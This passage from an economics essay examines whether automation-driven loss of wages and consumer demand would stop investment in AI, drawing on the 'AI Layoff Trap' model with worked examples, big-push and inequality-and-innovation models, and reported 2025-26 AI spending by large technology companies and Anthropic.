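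The decline also requires automation to lower wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models workers who save and retirees who spend their savings, much like "Robots Are Us". But in its main version, AI replaces people in some tasks and makes labour more valuable overall, so wages, consumption and growth all rise.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) argues that AI can also cause a capital shortage by making existing equipment obsolete. In his pessimistic scenario, capital depreciates by 6 per cent a year without automation and by about 18 per cent once firms have automated heavily. Much more investment then goes into replacing old equipment. Few households share in the gains from automation, low-skilled workers lose income, and the economy ends up with less capital and consumption. Capital and consumption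 both increase when AI is more productive, obsolescence is slower and ownership is wider.

Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. This is weak evidence about the country's future, because he chose several of the most important values, including the rate of obsolescence, to create the scenarios. But it suggests that economists cannot yet use these models to predict even whether automation will raise or lower the capital stock.

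### What each problem would mean for AI investment

The two explanations for a shrinking economy require opposite behaviour from the people who gain from automation.

| | Too little spending | Too little saving |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' extra income | They save most of it | They spend most of it |
| Interest rates | Stuck near zero | Very high |
| Machines | Many stand idle | There are too few |
| An AI company's problem | Finding customers | Finding affordable funding |
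| What would help | More consumption or investment | More saving |

Benzell thinks high interest rates are more likely than rates stuck at zero, because people who expect AI to make them richer have less reason to save. His podcast co-host Andrey Fradkin objected that many wealthy old people spend little and keep their money for their families. Their saving makes the shortage of savings that Benzell describes less likely, but it makes a shortage of spending more plausible if firms do not invest the money.

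The two problems could occur at different times. Imas described weak spending as a short-term danger and the loss of capital as a long-term one. This matters for the technology paradox because the shortage of capital would take decades to develop. Each period in "Robots Are Us" lasts 30 to 40 years. Ford's dates left less than one such period between the automation of ordinary jobs and the singularity, and forecasts from 2026 leave much less, so the decline would be too slow to stop AI before the singularity.

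A fall in spending could come within a few years, but it would not necessarily reduce investment in AI. In Fornaro and Wolf's model of a slump, output falls by 7 per cent while investment stays at its pre-automation level, though it would have been higher in a boom. Weak sales give firms less reason to buy equipment, but automation lets equipment do more of the work, and in the model these two effects cancel out exactly.

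While it continues, spending on AI also helps prevent the collapse. A company that builds a data centre pays construction workers and chip makers, and uses savings that might otherwise sit idle. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, when the central bank keeps everyone employed, interest rates rise at first because firms want to invest so much. The risk of weak demand grows after the building boom, when consumption has to replace the spending on new machines.

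## Why firms keep automating while their customers lose income

Ford's incentive premise is that when consumers have little to spend, firms stop buying machines that replace workers and investors stop paying for research into better machines. The first part may not follow from the demand collapse he fears. A firm gains nothing by making goods it cannot sell, but it can replace workers to make the same goods for less, and falling sales may give it more reason to do so.

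*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that foresee the loss of customers and automate anyway. Each firm keeps everything it saves on wages, but most of the spending its former workers cut would have gone to its rivals. The rivals' lost revenue is a demand externality, meaning a cost that falls on someone other than the firm that causes it.

### What a firm gains and loses by automating

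In the model, N identical firms sell the same product. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, and each task produces one unit of output whether a person or an AI does it. Four quantities determine how much the firms automate:

- The cost saving per task, *s* = *w* − *c*, is the wage minus the cost of AI.
- The demand lost per automated task is ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the old wage, from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's product.
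- The friction, *k*, measures how quickly automation gets harder. Firms start with the easiest tasks, and once they have automated a share *a*, fitting AI to the next task costs *k* × *a*.
- The number of firms, N, determines how widely the lost sales spread.

All the firms sell at one market price. When a displaced worker spends less, that price drops slightly for everyone, so the firm that made the layoff bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. One more automated task therefore adds *s* − ℓ/N − *ka* to its profit. The firm keeps automating until this reaches zero, at

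*a* = (*s* − ℓ/N) / *k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at

*a* = (*s* − ℓ) / *k*.

Neither share can go below 0 or above 100 per cent.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their income, workers spend half their income in the sector, *k* is 1 and there are seven firms. Each automated task then saves the firm 0.70 and reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, of which that firm loses 0.05. The formulas give the following results, averaged over all of a firm's tasks.

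| Per task | No automation | Best for the firms jointly | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' income | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.545 |
| Sales lost | 0 | 0.123 | 0.228 |
| Spending on AI | 0 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| Cost of fitting AI to the tasks | 0 | 0.061 | 0.211 |
| Gain in profit | 0 | 0.061 | 0.016 |

Once 35 per cent of tasks are automated, automating the next one saves a firm 0.70 and costs 0.35 to install. The net saving of 0.35 equals the sales that the seven firms together lose as a result, so as a group they should stop there. But the firm that automates the task bears only 0.05 of that loss, so it continues until the next task costs 0.65 to automate.

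When firms compete, workers' income is 28 per cent lower than it would be if firms jointly limited automation, and firms' profits rise by only about a quarter as much. Yet competing firms spend 86 per cent more on AI. Ford expects lost demand to halt automation, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas predict too much automation, with sales weakest in the same case where spending on AI is highest.

Neither formula includes the sector's total sales, so if buyers from outside the sector spent half as much, profits would drop but each firm would still automate 65 per cent of its tasks. Albrecht, in his reply to the "Ghost GDP" essay, quotes the remark that investing in AI only makes sense "if there is income to buy the things the AI is generating". That is true of AI that adds to output, but investing in AI that takes over existing work makes sense as long as the firm keeps its existing sales.

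Albrecht also disputes the essay's claim that layoffs feed on themselves and have "no natural brake". He writes that prices are the brake, since they fall until people buy more. In this model, prices do fall far enough for firms to sell everything they make, but the layoffs continue because one firm's decision hardly changes the price it receives.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the seven firms have agreed to automate only 35 per cent of their tasks, and one of them considers breaking the agreement. The profit it gains per task depends on what the other six do.

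| | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| This firm automates 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

In both columns the firm earns 0.045 more by automating 65 per cent. All seven firms make the same choice and earn 0.016 each, when they could have earned 0.061. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all cooperated.

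The outcome is worse when AI is easy to install but saves little. If AI costs 0.80 per task and there is no friction in installing it, each automated task saves 0.20 but reduces the sector's sales by 0.35. The firm that automates the task bears only 0.05 of that loss, so every firm automates everything, and each earns 0.15 less per task than if none had automated.

A partial agreement to automate less is of limited help, because its members have a reason to leave. If four of the seven firms in the first example maximise their joint profit, they automate 50 per cent of their tasks and gain 0.028 each, while the other three still automate 65 per cent and gain 0.046 each. A member that leaves gains 0.031, even after the remaining three respond by automating more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily see how much a rival has automated. By the time they find out, the rival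 has paid for the new system and will not reverse it.

Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* reads the model as a version of Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that damage the system they all depend on. The essay connects this idea with the economist James Crotty's "competitively coerced investment", in which firms buy equipment they expect to be a poor investment because they fear what will happen if only their rivals have it. In the model, firms would automate even without this fear. A firm certain that its rivals would hold back would still automate 65 per cent, because the saving on wages is reason enough.

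More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist bears the whole loss and chooses to automate 35 per cent, while two firms choose 52.5 per cent and fifty choose 69 per cent. With fifty firms, the profit gain shrinks to 0.002.

This result depends on workers spending their money in the sector that employs them. Tsoukalas said in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* that the lost demand "gets spread thin across the entire economy". If so, even a monopolist carmaker would lose few sales by dismissing its own staff, who spend most of their pay on rent, food and other things. The assumption that workers spend half their income in one sector is more plausible if the sector is the whole mass market, but that market has many thousands of firms instead of seven. This strengthens the result for Ford's question, since almost no employer is large enough to limit automation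 to protect its own sales.

### Wages, new firms and owners' spending

The first example holds wages fixed. If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and the wage falls to 0.8, AI saves only 0.50 per task. The seven firms then automate 46 per cent of tasks, although 22 per cent would be best for them jointly, and spending on AI drops from 0.195 to 0.138. If the wage falls to about 0.32, close to the cost of AI, they stop automating.

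Falling wages can therefore stop firms from buying AI, as Ford expects falling demand to do, but they do so by making people almost as cheap to employ. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this solution "Pyrrhic" because it removes the incentive to automate by impoverishing the workers who keep their jobs. They also doubt that wages could fall so far, given minimum wages and the cost of subsistence. The price of AI can fall too. If it drops from 0.3 to 0.1 while the wage drops from 1 to 0.8, the saving per task is still 0.70.

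In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the sector's product. A later part of the paper lets them spend a share of their profits on it, which makes each firm behave as if it had fewer rivals. If owners spent half their profits this way, the seven firms would behave like four and automate 61 per cent instead of 65. The level best for the firms as a group would remain 35 per cent. Owners' spending raises every firm's sales, but each firm still bears only part of the loss it causes, so its decision changes little.

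The paper finds that low profits usually don't drive out enough firms to end over-automation, because new firms keep entering as long as they can cover the cost of setting up. The exception is when so few firms remain that none of them automates. For example, suppose that AI costs 0.8 and installs without friction, and that each automated task takes 0.70 out of the sector's sales because workers spend everything they earn there. Firms then automate only if there are more than 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 of them.

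If outside buyers spend 6 and each firm's tasks add up to 1, three firms earn 2 each and automate nothing. If a fourth firm entered, competition would push all four to automate, and each would earn 1. If entering the market costs 1.4, the fourth firm stays out, although it would have earned 1.5 if nobody automated. The threat of lost demand prevents automation here only by keeping the fourth firm out. If entry cost 0.8, the fourth firm would enter and all four would automate.

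Better AI also widens the gap. If AI produces more per task than a person, a firm that automates faster than its rivals gains market share, but all the firms do this, so their shares stay the same. In the first example, with outside spending of 10 and each firm's tasks again totalling 1, AI that produces 20 per cent more per task raises automation from 65 to about 89 per cent, while the joint best stays at 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this counts only money. People also get more goods at lower prices, so better AI may still leave society better off.

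### Where the model could mislead

*When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a newsletter article about the paper, objects that the model assumes a closed sector, identical firms, fixed and known AI costs, and owners who spend nothing. The June 2026 version of the paper answers the last objection with the calculation above. The closed sector is a more serious problem, because the model doesn't track money that leaves it. For instance, what firms pay for AI becomes income for the staff and shareholders of AI suppliers. If they spent half of it in the sector, as workers do, 0.15 of the 0.35 in lost sales would return. Firms would then automate 67 per cent, although 50 per cent would be best. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17, but spending on AI would rise slightly.

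In the wider economy, falling interest rates could remove the loss altogether by leading others to borrow and spend what the owners save. The sales that one sector loses would then appear elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this objection for an economy that adjusts smoothly, but argue that the loss is real when rates are already near zero or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. They discuss these conditions only in words, because their model covers a single period and so has no saving, investment or interest rate. Ford's argument gets little support in either case, because demand either holds up or falls without stopping firms from automating.

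Fixed output is a bigger limitation for testing his premise. Each firm in the model always makes the same amount, and the price drops until someone buys it, so the model cannot produce a slump in which factories stand idle. In such a slump, firms would sell less and have fewer tasks to do, whether people or machines did them. In Imas's example of satiated owners, output fell by 48 per cent. If that happened here and firms automated 65 per cent of the remaining tasks, spending on AI would fall by about half, from 0.195 to about 0.10 per original task.

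Fixed output also means that the same goods are still sold, at a lower price, and the paper leaves this gain to buyers out of its comparison. With outside spending of 10, prices would be about 6 per cent lower under competition than under joint restraint. That would not compensate workers for losing 28 per cent of their income, but it makes the damage smaller in real terms than in money terms.

In the model, firms also decide only once, for one period. A real firm that pays for a robot up front has to stay in business long enough to recover the price. A $100,000 robot that saves $40,000 a year takes two and a half years to pay for itself, so a firm that expects to lose its customers in two years will not buy it. Ford's claim is more convincing for machines like this than for AI that a firm rents by the month and can cancel.

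The model takes the cost of AI as given, and nobody in it decides whether to develop a better system, so it can explain why firms use more AI but not who would pay for the next generation of it. Widespread use does not guarantee high revenue for AI companies. If the cost of AI in the first example falls from 0.3 to 0.1, firms automate 85 per cent of tasks instead of 65, but their spending on AI falls from 0.195 to 0.085 per task.

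### Whether displaced workers recover their income

The trap exists only if η is below 1, which means displaced workers do not fully recover their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each layoff would bring rival firms new sales, and firms would automate too little. With η at 1.2, the seven firms in the example would automate 71 per cent, although 80 per cent would be best for them jointly.

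Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think most economies automate too much, because research since the 1990s has found that workers who lose their jobs earn much less for a long time afterward. But sales depend on the income of all workers, and total American wages grew in the decades after the telephone operators lost their jobs. The losses of displaced workers are therefore weak evidence that workers as a whole will spend less.

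The uncertainty also affects the paper's preferred remedy, a tax on each automated task. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) find that a fixed tax of this kind does great harm if AI turns out to complement workers instead of replacing them.

Evidence from companies was still thin in 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In 2025, American employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of more than a million announced job cuts, or roughly 5 per cent. That figure may be too high because, as a reader of Unpopular Front pointed out, companies can use AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway. The household saving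 rate fell to 3.6 per cent in March 2026, so consumers had not begun the anxious saving that Ford predicted.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as a sign of the trap, above all in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. The test could miss cases like the example with seven firms, where the trap costs firms most of their possible gain but their profits still end up 0.016 per task higher than before AI. With seven firms, profits drop below their old level only if the sales lost per task exceed about 54 per cent of the saving, and in the example they are exactly half. Profits could also fall for another reason, since ordinary price competition passes cost savings on to customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs had not reached the scale their test needs, and that they have identified a weakness in the economy,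 not a crisis already under way.

### Investment that weak demand does deter

Economists have long known that a shortage of customers can stop investment. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country might fail to industrialise because no factory could find enough buyers until other factories were paying wages. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned the idea into a formal model in 1989. Economists call the solution a "big push", in which many industries invest at once.

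Suppose ten firms could each build a factory for 100. A factory earns 40 from existing customers, plus 8 for every other factory whose workers buy its goods. A firm that builds alone earns only 40, so it loses 60. If all ten build, each earns 40 + 9 × 8 = 112 and makes a profit of 12. A firm will build only if it expects at least eight others to build, so the country can stay poor even though industrialising would be profitable.

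The big push is much closer to Ford's view of investors, who hold back because they see no customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their own model its mirror image, since firms in the layoff trap make investments that harm them all, while firms in the big push fail to make investments that would benefit them all. The ten factory owners need only trust one another to build, because building is in each owner's interest once they believe the rest will do it. A similar understanding to limit automation would fail among the seven automating firms, because each gains by breaking it.

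The difference arises because the factory adds output and needs new customers, while AI that replaces a worker cuts the cost of output the firm already sells. Both models can be right about the same economy at the same time. In a slump, a restaurant chain might cancel new branches and still install ordering screens in the ones it has. Ford allowed for such a shift towards labour-saving machines in his own list of warning signs. Developing a more capable AI is closer to building the factory, because the developer pays first and has to find buyers later.

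## Whether investors keep paying for more capable AI

An AI company pays for research, chips and training before it sells anything. It earns the money back by charging customers more than the system costs to run. Investors have to predict how many customers there will be and how much each will pay.

Robert Reich, US labour secretary in the 1990s, revived Ford's question about those customers in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026). He wrote that people who work in AI had no answer when he asked who would buy their products once AI had destroyed millions of jobs. But employers buy AI too, and an employer that replaces a worker can pay for the AI with the wages it saves, though those savings shrink once job losses have pushed wages down.

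### Cheap labour as a brake on automation

Replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour with a machine that costs $10 an hour to run saves $20 an hour, but only $2 if wages fall to $12. The fall hurts the machine's developer most, because it has to recover its research costs from that saving. The table assumes that the research cost $20 billion, that employers will pay up to the full wage for the machine's work, and that a full-time job takes 2,000 hours a year.

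| Hourly wage | Developer's margin per hour | Hours of work needed to recover $20 billion | The same in full-time jobs for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 | 1 billion | 500,000 |
| $20 | $10 | 2 billion | 1 million |
| $12 | $2 | 10 billion | 5 million |
| $10 | $0 | Never recovered | Never recovered |

At a wage of $12 rather than $30, the machine has to do ten times as much work before the research pays for itself. Real employers would also want to keep part of the saving, so the developer would need even more customers.

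Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, measured how strongly inventors respond to wages. They identified patents for machinery that replaces workers, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, at 3,236 firms between 1997 and 2011. Because such firms often sell in several countries, the team estimated the wages each firm's customers paid. When low-skill wages rose by 1 per cent, the firms filed 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents about two years later. At that rate, a 10 per cent fall in wages would cut automation patents by 19 to 41 per cent.

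Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 brought more people into the labour market and made low-skilled workers cheaper. Afterwards, foreign equipment makers that relied more on German customers patented less automation than those that relied on them less.

This is good evidence that low wages discourage labour-saving inventions, but two other results weaken its support for Ford's argument. The same firms' other machinery inventions did not respond to wages, so cheap labour changed what they invented but did not stop them from inventing. High-skill wages had the opposite effect, of about the same size, because automated machinery needs skilled people to design and run it and is more attractive when their wages are low. If AI lowered all wages by the same percentage, the two effects would roughly cancel. This pattern may not hold for AI that replaces the skilled people themselves, and the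 patents are all for machinery and at least fifteen years old.

Lower running costs can also restore the incentive to invest. If the running cost in the example drops from $10 to $1 an hour, the developer earns $11 an hour even when the wage is $12. It then recovers its $20 billion by doing the work of about 900,000 people for a year.

Wages matter even less for work that machines already do. Once employers can buy an hour of machine work for $10, a developer whose new machine costs $4 an hour to run can charge up to $10. Whether workers would ask for $12 or $30 doesn't affect that limit, because both are more than $10. Wages would again reduce what the new machine could earn only if they fell below $10.

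Falling wages also limit the harm that Ford predicts, because they make some workers too cheap to replace. These workers keep their jobs, although badly paid ones, so wages and spending stop falling before they reach zero.

### Mass markets and rich buyers

Training an AI model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer needs either many customers or customers who will pay high prices. The distribution of income could therefore matter to investors even if total income held up.

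*Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) examines how income distribution affects the big-push problem of factories without enough customers, in countries where foreign trade is expensive. A boom in farming or exports can create those customers, but only if enough people share the income. If it all goes to a few landowners, they will not buy enough shirts and saucepans to support a factory. Ford's argument is similar, with the owners of AI companies in place of the landowners.

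Rich customers can, however, make up for small numbers by paying higher prices. Suppose a new product has 100 possible buyers, 90 with ordinary incomes and 10 who are rich. Extra copies cost nothing to make, and the seller must charge everyone the same price. Then income shifts from the 90 to the 10, while the total that all 100 are willing to pay stays at 1,300.

| | Each ordinary buyer will pay | Each rich buyer will pay | Highest revenue | Highest revenue if a rival product sells for 40 |
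|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 10 | 40 | 1,000, by selling to everyone | 1,000, by selling to everyone |
| After the shift | 2 | 112 | 1,120, by selling only to the rich | 400, by selling only to the rich |

If the product costs 900 to develop and has no rival, the shift in income makes it slightly more profitable. But if the rich can buy a similar product for 40, the shift makes the new product lose a lot of money, and investors will not fund it.

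*Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth?* (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2016) models these two effects for a whole economy. In the model, people buy one unit of each product or none, and older producers limit what innovators can charge. Some people are rich enough to buy every new product and spend the rest of their money on traditional goods. If money moves to them from poorer people, innovation slows because less is spent on new products. But if money moves from poor people to better-off people who still cannot afford everything new, innovation speeds up because the recipients will pay more for the next product.

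Automation that shifts income from workers to wealthy owners seems to harm growth unless new products are far better than old ones. If they are, innovators can charge so much that only the very richest can afford everything, and greater inequality speeds up growth. In Foellmi and Zweimüller's *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (2006), where no older producers limit prices, innovators gain more from higher prices than they lose from having fewer customers.

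Investment in more capable AI therefore depends heavily on competition. The developer of the first AI to cure a disease could charge wealthy patients very high prices, while the developer of a slightly better chatbot has to compete with free ones. Ford wrote in his 2009 appendix that investors would be very unlikely to fund advanced nanotechnology unless they could protect their designs from copying. AI developers could face the same problem if rivals copy their work within months, which would discourage investors even if nobody lost a job.

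### What the rich buy

Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union from 1946 to 1970, liked to tell a story about visiting a newly automated Ford engine plant. A manager asked him how he would collect union dues from the machines. Reuther replied that he was more worried about how the company would sell cars to them.

Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026) retell this story in *The Innovation Engel Curve* and use American spending records to examine the worry behind it. They matched 2.1 billion transactions made by about 604,000 households from 2015 to 2019 with the patents of the firms that received the money. The richest 1 per cent spent more at firms with few or no patents. When the team weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, this group's spending was 35 per cent less "innovation-intensive" than other people's. Firms that made more than half their sales to the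 biggest-spending 1 per cent held 5.8 patents on average, compared with 12.8 for other firms.

In the accompanying model, people eventually have enough of each mass-market product and spend the rest of their money on exclusive goods, which artisans make by hand. When inequality rises, developing new mass-market products becomes less profitable, so firms develop fewer. Carvalho and colleagues calculate that this explains 40 per cent of the slowdown in American growth per person, from 2.13 per cent a year in the 1980s to 1.65 per cent in the 2010s.

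That amounts to about 0.2 percentage points a year, a modest slowdown rather than the halt that Ford describes. Part of the slowdown follows from the assumption that nobody invents new kinds of exclusive goods. The artisans' wages in the model also rise when the rich buy more from them, whereas in Ford's economy most workers have lost their income.

Using shop-till records from 2004 to 2015, the economist Xavier Jaravel found that innovators follow rich customers (Equitable Growth, *Inflation inequality in the United States is due to imbalanced product innovation*, 2019). More new products appeared in categories popular with high-income households, such as organic food and craft drinks, and competition between these products held prices down. Annual inflation was 0.66 percentage points lower for those households than for poor ones.

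Both findings can be right, because Jaravel studied groceries and similar goods, and his high-income group is much larger than the top 1 per cent. Companies can also launch new products, such as beers, without patents. Together, the findings suggest that innovation would suffer more if income went to a few thousand families than if it went to the richest fifth of the population.

The spending records also show more accurately how much spending the rich would have to replace. In the data Carvalho and colleagues used, the poorer half of households accounted for 40.5 per cent of spending and the richest 5 per cent for 12.3 per cent. Official American figures for the same period put the share of the top 5 per cent at 17 per cent. Ford's figure in *Rise of the Robots*, nearly 40 per cent, is more than twice as high, probably because his source measured spending differently.

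If the poorer half halved its spending, total consumption would fall by about 20 per cent. The richest 5 per cent would have to spend more than two and a half times as much to make up for it. The lower figures help Ford's case, because his higher figure made the rich look like an easier replacement for the mass market than they are.

### Ford's prediction about labour-saving investment

Ford's forecast that weak consumer spending would push investment towards labour-saving technology fits badly with the technology paradox. The forecast comes first in his list of signs to watch for over the following 10 to 20 years. Ford expected many businesses to put off buying new technology and investors to put little money into start-ups, so that products that cut costs immediately would be "one of the few bright spots". Much of the effort would go into machine learning, so that employers could easily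 teach software to do new jobs. Office workers might be the first targets, because replacing low-paid manual workers often takes expensive machinery.

Twelve pages later, Ford argues that weak demand would stop investors from funding truly intelligent machines. Both statements can be true if, as he believed, the software that replaces clerks is a separate technology from truly intelligent machines.

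The AI models of 2026 are general-purpose, so a company that trains a better model to replace more accountants may also get one that is better at AI research. Ford predicted that weak demand would lead investors to put more money into labour-saving AI. If it does, that money will also fund some of the progress he expected weak demand to prevent.

The paradox can still hold only if the labour-saving boom ends too early, either because wages have fallen too far or because employers have run out of jobs that current models can do. Even a short boom could have lasting effects. Hémous and colleagues point out that firms must stop buying an existing machine once they all have it, whereas inventions can build on one another.

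### Buyers whose demand does not depend on wages

Wages limit the price of AI only where a person could do the work instead. If an AI system designed a drug that stopped Alzheimer's disease, its value would depend on what patients, insurers and governments would pay for the drug, and hardly at all on the wages of laboratory staff. Two hundred thousand wealthy patients paying $100,000 each would cover the $20 billion of research in the earlier example. Low wages would threaten this market less than the market for automated office work, but they could still shrink it, because many patients rely on insurance that they or their employers pay for out of earnings.

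As AI becomes more capable, more of its value could come from work of this kind. That is a problem for Ford, who treats the most advanced technology as the most dependent on a mass market. A cheap program that answers customers' telephone calls may depend on wages and mass consumption far more than a system that discovers new materials does.

Governments have paid for huge technical projects that had no customers. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and about $25 billion on the Apollo moon landings, neither adjusted for inflation. A government that believed a rival state was close to superintelligence would have a similar reason to spend, even during a recession at home. But taxes on wages would raise less as wages fell, so the government would have to tax capital, borrow or cut other programmes.

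### Rivalry and long-term commitments

AI companies also spend because they fear losing to one another. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. According to this summary, the company's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this would expect to fall behind if it saved money by selling its current model for a few more years.

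However, even when firms fear their rivals, their spending still depends on customer demand. In a standard economic model of a contest, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Four equal firms competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 18.75, for a total of 75. If weak demand halved the prize to 50, their total spending would also halve, to 37.5. Rivalry leads the firms to spend three quarters of the prize's value in both cases, so their spending falls in proportion to the prize.

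If consumer spending falls, the value to AI companies of building superintelligence first might not fall in proportion. If they expect whoever builds it first to control it, they may value it partly for power, scientific discovery or safety from a rival who might otherwise get there first. Those motives could keep them competing when ordinary sales look poor, provided that somebody keeps lending them money.

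Contracts signed years in advance also delay any decline. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of the spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to by late October. The count includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

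These contracts guarantee more computing power but not better AI. A company can use a data centre to train its next model or to serve customers with the one it already has. If money ran short, it could cut its research budget, keep selling the existing model and use the income to pay the rent. AI would then spread further through the economy while progress slowed.

A company may also be unable to pay what it has committed. Anthropic held $131 billion in October, according to Mowshowitz, about a sixth of what it had promised to spend. The rest has to come from future customers and investors, so Anthropic's suppliers depend on demand holding up for years.

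### The investment boom of 2025 and 2026

Investors had shown plenty of interest in AI by late 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies had spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they planned to spend as much as $740 billion, about 80 per cent more than in 2025.

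Governments were small customers by comparison. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Together the contracts were worth up to about 0.2 per cent of what the four technology companies spent that year. Private money paid for the boom, though governments could spend much more in an emergency.

The companies' own earnings no longer supplied all of that money. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion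 of shares and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027.

Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the same quarter. Its shares fell 7 per cent after it announced its results, though it still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities and told investors that it expected "to continue investing aggressively". *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) concluded that the AI boom now depended on whether capital markets were willing to fund it. Ford's argument relies on this dependence, because a company that has to sell shares and bonds every few months needs investors to expect a return, while one that spends its own profits can ignore their doubts for a long time.

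Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its profit margin rose to 36.2 per cent. Alphabet's shares still fell by more than 11 per cent after it published the results, partly because its search business grew more slowly than analysts had expected. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, called this "a ‘how do we pay for it’ problem not a ‘nobody wants it’ problem".

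Most of Google Cloud's customers are organisations. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed its growth to AI laboratories, capital markets, financial firms and businesses, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). This supports the view that firms can pay for AI when households do not. But the AI laboratories pay for cloud computing partly with investors' money, so their purchases are weak evidence that anyone will eventually buy what they make. The financial firms and businesses also depend on their own customers, many of whom live on wages.

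Household spending also funds AI through the other businesses of the companies investing in it. In the same quarter, Alphabet earned $63.4 billion from Google Search, about half its revenue. Most of that comes from advertisers, who pay to reach people with money to spend. If mass unemployment cut search revenue by 30 per cent and nothing else changed, Alphabet would take in about $19 billion less a quarter, and its free cash flow would fall from minus $9.1 billion to about minus $28 billion. Meta relies on advertising even more heavily, and Amazon sells directly to households. The companies that paid for much of the AI boom could therefore lose money they needed for AI investment, even if every AI customer kept buying.

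Anthropic's initial public offering showed how much money investors were still willing to provide. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company and its shareholders offered about $81 billion of stock on 19 November, and that the first day of trading valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. Investors were clearly uncertain what the company was worth, but few can have expected it to lose its customers.

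The boom supported the rest of the economy less than its size suggests. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because companies spent most of the money on imports. Including the stock market boom, he put the total at about 0.6 per cent. Spending on AI can replace some lost consumer demand, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, but much of the benefit goes to the countries that make the chips.

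### Why the boom does not test the paradox

Ford's claim is about what investors would do after automation has taken away most people's wages. Mass unemployment had not occurred by late 2026, and total employment in the American payroll data had risen since ChatGPT's release. So AI companies raised money while most of their customers, and their customers' customers, still had jobs.

The boom also does not confirm Ford's forecast that weak spending would push investors towards labour-saving technology. He added in a footnote that a strong recovery would also bring significant investment in robotics and AI, along with more investment in other technology. Heavy investment in AI is therefore consistent with either a weak or a strong economy. His forecast would have real support only if AI investment rose while consumer spending and other investment fell.

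The boom is some evidence of what investors expect. By 2026 they had heard many warnings that the "vibrant market" Ford thought they needed might shrink. Reich reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would disrupt jobs on a larger scale than any earlier technology. A few months later, investors still bought shares in his company. Some may have doubted that the job losses would come, while others may have thought that AI would make money regardless, or planned to sell before anything went wrong. Only those who thought AI would make money regardless would keep funding it through the conditions Ford describes, and we can't tell from share prices how many investors believe that.

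## Whether sudden mass job losses could halt investment

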